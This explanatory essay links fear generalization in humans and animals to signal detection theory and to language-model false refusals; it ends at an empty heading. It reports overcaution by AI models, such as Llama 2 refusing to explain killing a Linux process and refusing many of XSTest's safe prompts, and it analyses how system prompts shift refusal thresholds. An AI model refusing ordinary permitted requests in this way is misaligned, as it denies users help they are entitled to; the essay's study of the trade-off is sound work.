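# Are false alarms unavoidable for any learned harm-avoidance policy?

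## What would it mean for false alarms to be unavoidable?

A harm-avoidance policy is a rule for when to hold back from an action, or refuse a request, because it may cause harm. People and animals learn such rules largely from bad experiences. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, train them on examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer. Any such policy can allow something harmful, which is a miss, or avoid something harmless, which is a false alarm. Some false alarms plainly come from poor learning, but it is less clear whether good learning could get rid of them all.

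Yu, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2023) open *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* with the example of someone who avoids every dog after being bitten by one. Some wariness after a bite is useful, since the next dog may bite too, but it becomes a burden when it spreads to a wide range of harmless dogs.

Language models can also raise false alarms. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat how to kill a Linux process. "Kill" is the ordinary command for stopping a process, or running program, that has frozen. The model refused on the grounds that it is "not appropriate or ethical to intentionally harm or terminate processes". Its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, stressed safety. Without the system prompt, it answered correctly.

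In both cases, a response suited to something harmful has spread to something harmless that resembles it. The bitten person's response is easier to justify, because some unfamiliar dogs do bite.

### Four outcomes, two quantities

A policy either avoids a case or goes ahead with it, and the case is either harmful or harmless. That gives four outcomes.

| | The case is harmful | The case is harmless |
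|---|---|---|
| The policy avoids or refuses | Hit | False alarm |
| The policy goes ahead | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that the policy avoids, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it avoids. These terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint signals. In that theory, the fourth outcome is usually called a "correct rejection", as in the primer in *Beyond detection rate*, because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. Some work on AI reverses the coding. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) concerns when a model should act, and it defines a hit as acting when one should, so a cautious model there has few false alarms and many misses.

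Suppose a policy gives every request a score for how harmful it looks. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the scores in each group scatter, and some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. The policy's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in units of the scatter. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer has no sensitivity if the two groups overlap entirely. The policy's criterion, written c, is the score above which it refuses, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A policy with a lower criterion refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless.

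Take a policy with a sensitivity of 2, scores that follow bell curves of equal width, and 100 requests of each kind.

| Criterion | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Low (c = −1) | 98 | 50 |
| Midway (c = 0) | 84 | 16 |
| High (c = 1) | 50 | 2 |

Sliding the criterion along the whole scale produces a continuous series of such pairs, which form the policy's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve when plotted. Moving along the curve reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A policy with a sensitivity of 3 has a better curve. With its criterion midway, it would refuse 93 of the harmful requests and 7 of the harmless ones, which is better than 84 and 16 on both counts.

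### The claim worth arguing about

Taken literally, the claim that false alarms are unavoidable is false. A policy that never refuses anything has none.

This problem arises in practice when measuring false refusals, which are false alarms by a language model. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score on the safe set. Mistral 7B, run without a safety prompt, at least partly refused only 4 of the safe prompts, but it fully complied with 64% of the unsafe ones. By contrast, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, run with its original system prompt, at least partly refused every unsafe prompt and about 60% of the safe ones.

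The serious claim is that false alarms cannot reach zero while misses also stay low. This is true of the policy in the example, because its bell curves overlap everywhere and the false-alarm rate therefore reaches zero only when the hit rate does. But that follows from a sensitivity of 2, which not every learner must have. Even if one trained model has to trade false alarms against misses, a better-trained model can make fewer of both. Showing that false alarms are unavoidable for any learner requires showing that something keeps the scores of harmful and harmless cases overlapping however well the learner learns.

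### Where false alarms come from

The same false alarm can have different causes, which are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. In each of two experiments by Yu and colleagues, 40 people saw circles of various sizes, one of which sometimes preceded a painful electric shock. On every trial they estimated the circle's size and rated how strongly they expected a shock. When people expect shocks from all the circles alike, researchers have traditionally taken this as a sign of a strong tendency to generalize. Yu and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for other explanations.

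Only 5% of participants in the first experiment and 7.5% in the second were true overgeneralizers, who had learned which circle was dangerous but still kept at least 70% of the learned response for the circle least like it. Another 35% in the first experiment and 10% in the second had not learned the link between circle and shock. The shock followed the dangerous circle half the time in the first experiment and 83% of the time in the second, which also added a circle that signalled safety. Because the shock rate and the safety signal changed together, their separate effects are unknown. A further 12.5% in the first experiment and 45% in the second responded to the size they perceived, and part of their fear of harmless circles came from mistaking one circle for another. The rest either responded to the circles' actual sizes or fitted no group clearly.

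For harm-avoidance policies in general, it helps to separate four sources of false alarms.

A learner may have had too few examples to locate the boundary between harmful and harmless cases. After one bite, it can't tell whether only that dog is dangerous or dogs in general are, and a cautious learner will draw the boundary wide. Training can remove false alarms of this kind if it includes harmless cases close to the boundary. This seems to work in people. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* reports that practice in telling stimuli apart reduced avoidance of the harmless ones.

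More examples do not help, however, when a policy's features are too coarse to express the boundary. A policy that looks only for the word "kill" must treat "kill a person" and "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) alike. Ten million examples would give it an excellent estimate of how often "kill" appears in harmful requests, but it still could not tell these two requests apart. Röttger and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the refusals they saw. They guess that words such as "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because Meta had not published the data.

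The remedy here is better features, or better use of the features already present. Better use matters for language models because they represent far more about a sentence than its keywords. Llama 2's refusals often mentioned the fact that made a prompt safe. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". The model had picked up the context but refused anyway. Further training could plausibly teach it to use that context when deciding whether to refuse.

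Training cannot teach a policy to distinguish two cases that look identical but differ in harm. A question about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed could come from a worried parent or a would-be poisoner. This is a dual-use request, meaning that its answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. If both people type the same words and the policy sees only the words, it has no way to refuse one and answer the other. Training can teach it how often such questions come from poisoners, but the policy needs more information about the case to tell who is asking this time.

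How many cases look identical to a policy depends on what it can observe. From across the street, a friendly dog may look just like the one that bit, but talking to its owner may be enough to tell them apart. So an error that no policy could avoid with one set of inputs may be easy to avoid with more informative ones.

Finally, someone may set the criterion low on purpose because misses are worse than false alarms. Human observers adjust their criterion to the payoffs. *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem*, a study of how people judge whether faces are trustworthy, describes response biases as possible evolutionary adaptations for minimizing the worse error. Röttger and colleagues defend a similar policy for language models, arguing that it may be worth refusing a harmless question about staging a massacre for a television show if answering it would let people obtain dangerous instructions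 by calling them fiction.

Training can also remove these false alarms by raising the criterion, but that causes more misses, which whoever set the criterion low may reasonably be unwilling to accept. A low criterion causes false alarms only where the policy's scores for harmful and harmless cases overlap. If the scores separated the cases completely, the policy could have a low criterion and still never refuse a harmless request, as long as the criterion stayed in the gap. Deliberate caution therefore increases the number of false alarms only where one of the other three sources has already made them possible.

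A low criterion is not always deliberate. Llama 2's designers presumably did not intend it to refuse requests about killing Linux processes. Röttger and colleagues' figures suggest that its system prompt lowered the criterion and left sensitivity almost unchanged. The 70-billion-parameter model fully refused 99.5% of unsafe prompts and 38% of safe ones with the system prompt, and 97.5% and 14% without it. On the bell-curve model, those rates imply a sensitivity of about 2.9 with the prompt and 3.0 without it. These estimates rest on a handful of unsafe prompts. By contrast, the same calculation for Mistral 7B shows sensitivity rising from about 1.7 to 2.5 when a safety prompt is added. Even irrelevant input can shift a criterion. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in models that take both pictures and text, although an empty picture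 carries no information about whether a request is harmful.

### Two readings of the evidence from language models

Researchers who make language models refuse a larger share of harmful requests have often found that the models also refuse a larger share of harmless ones. There are two ways to read this.

The trade-off between misses and false refusals may be unavoidable because harmful and harmless requests themselves overlap. In that case, a developer who wants fewer misses must accept more false refusals. Alternatively, the trade-off may result from immature training, with the overlap lying in how current models represent requests or in how their refusals use those representations. In that case, better methods will reduce both errors together.

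*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports tests of 13 models under system prompts with different priorities. In all 13, prompts that stressed refusal produced a lower criterion than prompts that stressed answering. More explicit instructions also lowered the criterion, while average sensitivity stayed at about 2.4. A developer who can change only the system prompt is therefore mostly limited to trading false alarms against misses. But the models differed greatly in sensitivity, so the limits of the weakest ones are not limits on language models in general. Among the models tested on the full set of 850 requests, sensitivity ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. With a midway criterion, the least sensitive model would refuse 31% of harmless requests and miss 31% of harmful ones, while the most sensitive would make each error about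 7% of the time.

Training can also alter the trade-off within a single model. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that refusals of toxic prompts and of merely toxic-looking ones rose together during standard safety training, as the forced reading would predict. They traced this to the model treating the two kinds of prompt as similar, so that learning to refuse one carried over to the other. They then added an earlier stage of training that pushed the model's internal representations of the two kinds apart. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmless prompts answered on a test set not used in that training rose from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. This supports the immature-training reading, at least for small models. It does not show how far the improvement can go, since the improved model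 still refused 29% of those harmless prompts.

Röttger and colleagues wrote their safe prompts to be clearly safe to a human reader, so the wording is enough to settle each case. A false refusal on one of these prompts therefore cannot result from missing information. It may reflect poor features or a low criterion, but it is little evidence about dual-use requests, where the wording does not settle the matter. One can consistently accept the immature-training reading for the Linux question and the forced reading for the question about cleaning products.

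## Why does a learned aversion spread to harmless things that resemble the harmful one?

Psychologists study how a learned response spreads by creating one in the laboratory, usually through conditioning, and then testing it on new things. In conditioning, an animal or a person meets a stimulus, such as a tone or a coloured light, together with food or a shock, until it responds to the stimulus alone. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before feeding. They also salivated at other sounds, and did so more when the pitch was closer to the original (Hong, 2023, *Universal law of generalization (1)*).

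In 1956, Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured how a learned response spreads to similar stimuli. They rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm), then showed them other wavelengths. The birds pecked most at 550 nm, and less the further a colour was from it in either direction. Plotting the pecks against wavelength gives a hill-shaped curve called a generalization gradient. Learned fear produces curves of the same kind, and false alarms are the fear responses to harmless stimuli on the slopes of the curve.

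### Training against a safe stimulus

When a learner also meets a similar stimulus that nothing follows, its response curve becomes steeper on that side, and the peak can move away from that stimulus. Psychologists call this movement a peak shift. In the late 1950s, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at 550 nm light and gave them nothing for pecking at 560 nm. *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) describes how the birds then strongly preferred 540 nm to the rewarded 550 nm, though their pecking dropped sharply by 530 nm.

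Kenneth Spence had published an explanation in 1937, two decades before the experiment. In his account, reward at 550 nm builds a tendency to respond, lack of reward at 560 nm builds a tendency to hold back, and both tendencies spread to neighbouring colours. The bird's behaviour depends on the difference between the two. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, using two bell curves with a standard deviation of 12 nm and heights of 100 and 80.

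| Wavelength | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 540 nm | 71 | 20 | 51 |
| 550 nm (rewarded) | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| 560 nm (unrewarded) | 71 | 80 | −9 |

The rewarded colour loses more than half its strength because it is so close to the unrewarded one. The colour at 540 nm starts out weaker but loses much less, so it ends up stronger.

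If fear works the same way, someone who receives shocks with a 550 nm light and never with a 560 nm light could end up most afraid of 540 nm, even though it never came with a shock. Safe experience with 560 nm would have removed false alarms at longer wavelengths but not at shorter ones. The remedy is safe experience on both sides of 550 nm. *When time matters* describes conditioning experiments with safe stimuli on both sides of the reinforced one. The tendencies to hold back learned from the two sides should cancel out, and the experiments produced no peak shift.

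People do not always generalize as Spence's model predicts. Livesey and McLaren trained 32 people to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green, then tested them on 15 hues. At first, accuracy was higher for hues a few steps beyond the trained ones than for the trained ones, and dipped slightly at the extremes, much as it would in pigeons. Later in testing, the dip disappeared and people did best on the most extreme hues. In a second experiment, the early peak shift appeared in people who could not describe the difference between the two greens. Those who could had a rule, such as "bluer means right", which is easiest to apply to the hues furthest from the trained ones.

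Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, found that people who have learned a rule can also go back to responding by similarity. When a rule was useful on only half of the test trials, participants again showed a peak shift, which suggests that they had stored what the stimuli looked like alongside the rule. These experiments involved no danger, but they suggest that a person who concludes "the bigger the dog, the worse the bite" may fear an enormous, placid dog more than the one that bit them, which resemblance alone would not explain.

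### Deriving the gradient from ignorance

Spence's account assumes that learned tendencies spread. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard asked why they spread, and why the gradients have such similar shapes across species and senses.

Shepard first had to decide how to measure resemblance. Physical measures such as wavelength give gradients of many different shapes, and some rise again as the physical difference grows. Hong gives the example of tones an octave apart, which can share a response more than tones closer together in frequency. Shepard therefore worked backwards from the responses. He used experiments in which people learned a separate name for each stimulus, and counted how often they gave one stimulus the name of another. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, then placed the stimuli as points in a "psychological space", with the pairs people confused more often closer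 together. The method requires only that generalization fall with distance, without assuming a particular shape for the fall. In case after case, the shape was close to an exponential curve, which drops by the same proportion with each equal step.

Shepard explained this curve as the solution to an inference problem. A learner has found one harmful thing, which belongs to a harmful kind. Things of that kind occupy a region of the space, which Shepard called a consequential region. The learner knows one point inside the region but not where its edges are.

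A forager falls ill after eating a berry 10 mm across. All berries within some unbroken range of sizes, which includes 10 mm, are poisonous. How likely is a berry d mm larger to be poisonous too?

If the harmful range has a known width s, the 10 mm berry is equally likely to lie anywhere within it. A berry larger by d is poisonous only if the range extends at least d above 10 mm, which has probability (s − d)/s when s is greater than d, and zero otherwise. With a range 4 mm wide, a berry 1 mm larger has a 75% chance of being poisonous and a berry 2 mm larger has a 50% chance. The probability falls gradually with the difference in size even when the forager knows the range's exact width, because the forager still doesn't know its position.

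The forager usually doesn't know the width either. Suppose that before eating the berry, all the forager has to go on is a rough average width. The distribution that assumes the least beyond an average is the exponential one, in which the probability of a width s is proportional to e^(−λs). Finding a poisonous berry changes this, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to include whatever berry the forager happens to pick. Weighting each width by s gives the distribution

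p(s) = λ²s·e^(−λs),

which has an average of 2/λ. The chance that the larger berry is poisonous is then the average of (s − d)/s over all widths greater than d:

g(d) = ∫ λ²s·e^(−λs) · (s − d)/s ds, from s = d to infinity.

The s in the distribution cancels the s in the denominator. Writing t for s − d, which runs from zero to infinity, gives

g(d) = e^(−λd) · λ² ∫ t·e^(−λt) dt.

The remaining integral equals 1/λ², and this cancels the λ² in front of it. That leaves

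g(d) = e^(−λd).

If the average width is 4 mm, λ is 0.5. A berry 1 mm larger or smaller than the first has a 61% chance of being poisonous. The chance falls to 37% at a difference of 2 mm and to 14% at 4 mm.

Suppose that being poisoned is nine times as bad as going without a good berry. The forager then does best to avoid any berry with more than a 10% chance of being poisonous, which covers sizes from about 5.4 to 14.6 mm. On average, only 3.6 mm of that 9.2 mm range is poisonous, so about 60% of the sizes the forager avoids are harmless, even though it has reasoned perfectly from the evidence. After a single bad experience, a learner cannot avoid most of the harm without false alarms like these.

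Shepard and Kannappan report in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* that any reasonable distribution of widths gives roughly the same curve, although the exact exponential depends on the distribution. The derivation depends more on the assumption that harmful things lie together in one unbroken region of the space. Shepard and Kannappan argue that natural selection would have favoured a space in which natural kinds form compact regions, so that things close together tend to have the same consequences. A learner whose space puts "kill a process" next to "kill a person" could reason in the same way and raise false alarms that a better space would have prevented.

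### How more examples narrow the spread

Suppose the forager safely eats an 11 mm berry. Since the poisonous range is unbroken, it cannot extend past 11 mm, so all false alarms above that size disappear. The chance that a 10.5 mm berry is poisonous falls from 78% to 44%. Under Shepard's distribution, how far the range extends upwards is independent of how far it extends downwards, so the chances at the lower end do not change, and a 9 mm berry is still 61% likely to be poisonous.

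This differs from peak shift, where safe experience on one side changes which stimulus gets the strongest response. Spence's subtraction can shift a peak only if the gradients have rounded tops. Subtracting one sharply pointed exponential from another of the same width leaves the peak where it was. Hong notes that when stimuli are very similar, noise in perceiving or remembering them turns the exponential into a bell curve. Hanson's two wavelengths were close together, so his pigeons may have shifted their preference partly because they could not perceive or remember each colour exactly.

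Further harmful examples can also narrow the spread, depending on how the learner comes across them. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths worked this out in 2001. Suppose the forager's examples are a random sample of poisonous berries, and all of them fall between 9 and 11 mm. If the poisonous range were 4 mm wide, half of the examples on average should have fallen outside those 2 mm. Each new example inside them therefore halves the plausibility of any particular 4 mm range relative to the 2 mm one. Three examples reduce it to an eighth, and ten to about a thousandth. But if the forager picks berries of various sizes and then finds out which are poisonous, another poisonous berry between 9 and 11 mm gives no information about where the range ends. The forager can learn that only from berries outside those limits. In both cases, examples that cover a wider range of sizes rightly widen the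 aversion.

With enough of the right examples, the gradient should steepen into a sharp drop at the boundary between harmful and harmless stimuli. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a small neural network that learned about 20 stimuli arranged in a line, of which 5 had an important consequence. When the 5 were neighbours, the network came to respond almost fully to all of them and hardly at all to the other 15. Learning was slower when the 5 were scattered among the rest, because what the network learned about each stimulus kept spreading to neighbours of the opposite kind. False alarms that come from not knowing the boundary are therefore avoidable in principle, but a forager that avoids every doubtful berry will not collect the examples needed to remove them.

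### Do people generalize only because they cannot tell stimuli apart?

Shepard insisted that generalization is "a cognitive act, not merely a failure of sensory discrimination" (quoted in Hong). On this view, the forager can see that the second berry is larger but avoids it because it might still be poisonous. The rival view is that people fear a harmless stimulus mostly when they mistake it for the harmful one. Shepard's own data fit both views, because people would also give one stimulus the name of another if they had confused the two.

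Experiments on human fear test this more directly. In 2008, Shmuel Lissek and colleagues introduced a design that many of them have followed, using ten rings of increasing size. A shock could follow the ring at one end of the series but never followed the other nine. The researchers measured how hard people blinked at a sudden noise, a reflex that fear strengthens. The blink was strongest for the dangerous ring and weakened gradually as the rings became less like it.

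A gradient of this kind fits either view, because nobody had measured which rings each person could tell apart. In *A parametric study of fear generalization to faces and non-face objects*, Holt, Boeke and colleagues (2014) first measured how well each participant could tell similar images apart. They analysed data from 47 men, about half of whom saw computer-generated faces while the rest saw abstract blobs. Each man looked at an image, then tried to pick it out from a pair in which the other image was a blend of it and a second face or blob. His threshold was the degree of blending at which he was right 75% of the time. The researchers then paired one of the two original images with a mild shock and tested him on five blends that differed from it by one eighth, one quarter, one half, one, and one and a half times his threshold.

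They measured sweating by the skin's electrical conductance. While an image was on the screen, only the blend closest to the dangerous image raised skin conductance above the level for the safe one. In the seconds afterwards, the second-closest blend did too, and the increases for the next two fell just short of statistical significance. The blend beyond the threshold had no reliable effect. The body's fear response spread only to images the men could hardly distinguish from the dangerous one, as the confusion view predicts.

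The men's own judgements generalized further. When asked afterwards how likely it was that a shock had ever followed each image, they rated all five blends above the safe image, including the one beyond the threshold. Holt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fear did not generalize beyond the threshold on any measure. For the ratings, this conclusion depends on their choice of baseline. Everyone had rated the safe image at exactly zero, so the researchers also compared the blends with the most distant blend. That comparison cannot detect generalization to the most distant blend itself.

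Beliefs about danger may spread to things that people can tell apart from the harmful one. *Generalized expectancy of threat in threatening compared to safe contexts* (Aslanidou, Andreatta and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough check. In the study, 47 students saw two faces, one of which usually came before a recorded scream, and then four blends of the two. On a scale from 0 to 100, they expected a scream 41 points more after the dangerous face than after the safe one. For the blend second-closest to the dangerous face, the difference from the safe face was 14 points. When the students compared each blend with the dangerous face at the end, seeing one after the other, they recognized this blend as different 81% of the time.

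If the students had feared this blend only when they mistook it for the dangerous face, the difference would have been about 8 points (19% of the full 41), but it was 14. Arousal ratings for the third-closest blend show a similar excess. Students recognized it as different 94% of the time but still rated it 0.6 points more arousing than the safe face on a nine-point scale. Confusion alone would predict a difference of about 0.2 points.

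These excesses are only about twice their standard errors. The comparison may also understate confusion, since distinguishing two faces seen in quick succession is easier than recognizing one face in the middle of a long series. Holt and colleagues' thresholds have the same weakness.

There is good evidence that confusion matters as well. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it explained part of many people's fear of harmless circles. Another sign is that fear still increases with resemblance after people have had plenty of chances to learn where the danger ends. *The impact of inherently aversive contexts on visuocortical processing of generalized threat* (Stegmann and Gamer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 52 people saw striped patches at eight different tilts, 18 times each. A painful shock always followed the 45-degree patch and never followed the others. People still expected shocks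 after the other patches, and more so the closer their tilt was to 45 degrees. If ignorance of the boundary were the only cause, they should have come to fear only the 45-degree patch. The nearest patches differed from it by only 10 degrees, which is easy to misjudge or misremember when the patches appear one at a time.

A learned aversion probably doesn't spread only because people can't tell the harmless thing from the harmful one, although the laboratory evidence for this is weaker than Shepard's confident wording suggests. The better evidence comes from people who use rules, since they extend what they have learned to stimuli that look nothing like the originals. The two causes call for different treatment. Someone who mistakes one tilt for another needs sharper perception or a better look, and a hundred safe trials may not help much. Someone who sees the difference and is still afraid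 needs evidence that the second thing is safe.

### Frightening surroundings

The setting can also cause false alarms. In the second part of their experiment, Stegmann and Gamer showed the striped patches in front of either unpleasant or neutral photographs. When the photograph was unpleasant, people expected shocks slightly more from all the patches and their pupils widened more, but the gradient kept its shape, so these responses did not spread to a wider range of harmless patches. Aslanidou and colleagues found much the same with screams. People expected more of them in the setting where screams had occurred, but the gradient was no wider there in any of their measures. They had predicted a wider gradient, partly because an earlier experiment using pictures of rooms had found sweating responses to more of the harmless stimuli in the threatening room. Their own settings differed only in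 the black shapes at the corners of the screen, which may have been too subtle to have that effect.

If a person expects more harm from every stimulus, more harmless ones will pass their threshold for avoidance, even though the person is no worse at telling safe from dangerous. Similarly, a stricter system prompt made language models refuse more requests of every kind in Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests. Expecting more harm is reasonable in a place where harm is more common. But in Stegmann and Gamer's experiment, the photographs did not affect the chance of a shock. Shocks followed the 45-degree patch just as reliably in front of a neutral picture as in front of an unpleasant one.

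## When must a policy trade missed harms against false alarms?

Someone who becomes more fearful in a dangerous place has lowered their criterion for treating something as a threat, and may be right to. Signal detection theory lets us calculate how low the criterion should go. It also lets us identify which policies can reduce missed harms or false alarms only by accepting more of the other, and which could still reduce both.

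### Calculating sensitivity and criterion

Researchers usually can't see the scores that a policy gives to harmful and harmless cases. They can only count refusals, so they assume the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width and work backwards from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA. They use a function called z, which takes the share of a bell curve that lies below a point and gives that point's distance from the centre in standard deviations. About 84% of the curve lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. Likewise, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

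A hit rate of 84% means that the criterion lies one standard deviation below the average score of the harmful cases. A false-alarm rate of 16% means that it lies one standard deviation above the average of the harmless ones. The averages must then be two standard deviations apart. In general,

d′ = z(H) − z(FA),

and the criterion's distance from the midpoint is

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

Rearranging the formula for d′ gives the ROC curve:

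H = Φ[z(FA) + d′],

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance back into a share. With a sensitivity of 2, a false-alarm rate of 1% goes with a hit rate of 37%, a rate of 10% with 76%, and a rate of 30% with 93%. The first false alarms bring many extra hits, and later ones bring fewer.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how a policy trades missed harms against false alarms. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports that two language models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to use a software tool. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most questions, including many where it should not have.

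The formulas fail when a policy makes no errors of one kind, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this with a standard correction that adds half a refusal to each count and one case to each total. After the correction, a model that made no errors on XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts would have a sensitivity of about 5.7, and the same perfect performance on a longer test would give a higher value. A perfect score also would not prove that the model never raises false alarms, since a model that refuses 1% of safe prompts has about an 8% chance of refusing none of 250.

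### The best rule for given evidence

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best rule for using any given evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the case is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the case is harmless.

Suppose the forager now judges berries by colour. The figures are invented.

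| Colour | Share of poisonous berries | Share of safe berries | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Orange | 25% | 8% | 3.1 |
| Yellow | 15% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Green | 0% | 60% | 0 |

If the forager is willing to give up 10% of the safe berries, the best rule is to avoid red and orange berries, which make up exactly 10% of the safe berries and 85% of the poisonous ones. If the forager ate the orange berries, they could avoid some yellow ones instead and still give up no more than 10% of the safe berries. But they could avoid only about a quarter of the yellow berries, which would include 4% of the poisonous berries, compared with the 25% that are orange. Every departure from the order in the last column has this effect, because it replaces evidence that has a high ratio with evidence that has a lower one.

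By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule with a given false-alarm rate has a higher hit rate than the rule that refuses when the likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold. (If a colour's ratio equals the threshold, the forager may have to avoid only some berries of that colour, chosen at random.) When the scores of harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, the ratio rises steadily with the score, so refusing above a certain score is the best rule for those scores. With unequal widths it may not be, because an extremely low score can also be a sign of harm if the harmful cases' scores are more spread out.

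The lemma limits how well any policy can do with the available evidence, but a particular policy may do much worse. A second forager, for example, has never learned to tell orange berries from yellow ones. To this forager, the two colours form one group with 40% of the poisonous berries and 38% of the safe ones, which is almost useless as evidence. The second forager avoids only 68% of the poisonous berries while giving up the same 10% of safe ones.

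So a policy must accept more false alarms to reduce its misses only once it is on the best ROC curve that its evidence allows. The forager who can tell orange from yellow is on that curve. The other forager could use the information they already have to avoid more poison without giving up any more safe berries.

### When both errors can be zero

A policy can avoid both errors entirely only if harmful and harmless cases never produce the same evidence. Green berries are always safe, but red, orange and yellow ones can be safe or poisonous. The forager can avoid every poisonous berry only by giving up all three of those colours, which means losing 40% of the safe berries, and can avoid every false alarm only by eating everything.

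The amount of overlap limits how good any policy can be. For each colour, the forager either eats the berries and suffers that colour's share of the poison, or avoids them and loses that colour's share of the safe food. The smaller of these two shares is 2 percentage points for red, 8 for orange, 15 for yellow and 0 for green. These sum to 25, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate must add up to at least 25%, however long the forager practises.

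For two bell curves of equal width, the lowest possible sum of the miss and false-alarm rates is 32% at a sensitivity (d′) of 2, 4.6% at 4 and 0.3% at 6. The sum never reaches zero because bell curves have no end, but their shape is an assumption of the model, not a finding about harmful and harmless things. Even an error-free policy gets a finite d′ after the correction for error rates of zero. When a policy makes both kinds of error, its scores for harmful and harmless cases may overlap even though the evidence does not, as with the forager who confuses orange and yellow. Measuring a policy's d′ therefore cannot show that its false alarms are unavoidable. Showing that requires identical evidence from harmful and harmless cases, such as the same question typed by people with different intentions.

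### How much caution the costs justify

The lemma gives the best curve, but the best point on that curve depends on how common harm is and how bad each error is.

Let p be the share of all cases that are harmful, and q the probability that a particular case is harmful once the policy has seen the evidence. Refusing is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. Going ahead has an expected cost of q times the cost of a miss. Refusing is therefore better when

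q/(1 − q) > cost of false alarm / cost of miss.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

q/(1 − q) = likelihood ratio × p/(1 − p).

Putting the two together, the policy should refuse when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of false alarm / cost of miss].

The cost of a miss here means the extra loss from going ahead when refusing would have been right.

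Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 99 × 1/50, or 1.98, so the policy should refuse any request that is at least 1.98 times as likely to appear among harmful requests as among harmless ones. This is the same as refusing any request with more than about a 2% chance of being harmful.

In the bell-curve model, the likelihood ratio at the criterion is e^(d′c), so the best criterion is c = ln(1.98)/d′. With a sensitivity of d′ = 2, c is 0.34, which is above the midpoint. The policy should lean slightly towards answering because harmless requests are 99 times as common as harmful ones, although misses are 50 times as bad as false alarms.

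The table shows what the best policy does with 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 50.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are false alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 1,172 | 96% | 4,000 |
| 2 | 74 | 890 | 92% | 2,200 |
| 3 | 90 | 416 | 82% | 920 |
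| 4 | 97 | 148 | 61% | 320 |
| 6 | 100 | 9 | 8% | 19 |

At a sensitivity of 2, the best policy refuses 9% of harmless requests, and about 92% of its refusals are false alarms. Its total loss is still less than half the 5,000 that would result from answering everything, so looking only at the refusals makes the policy seem worse than it is. Answering everything would lead to the greater loss even though it would be the right decision for 99% of requests, compared with 91% for the best policy.

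At a sensitivity of 4, the best policy refuses 1.5% of harmless requests and catches 97% of harmful ones. Most of its refusals are still false alarms because harmful requests are rare, but it produces a sixth as many false alarms as before and about an eighth as many misses.

The best policy also depends heavily on the cost ratio, which signal detection theory does not provide. With a sensitivity of 2 and equal costs, the best policy refuses only 10% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, it refuses 44% and 1.6%, and at a hundred times, 84% and 16%. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, stress that small differences in cost have the largest effects. This holds for the probability of harm needed to justify a refusal, which falls from 50% to 9% as the ratio rises from one to ten, but only from 9% to 1%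 as it rises from ten to a hundred. When harm is rare, though, most requests have a low probability of harm, so the drop from 9% to 1% adds far more refusals of harmless requests than the drop from 50% to 9%.

The same formula can convert a change in criterion into a change in the relative weight of misses and false alarms. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, the average criterion was 0.55 under system prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing. At the tests' average sensitivity of about 2.4, we would expect this shift from a policy that began to weight misses 1.8 times as heavily.

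### The smoke-detector principle

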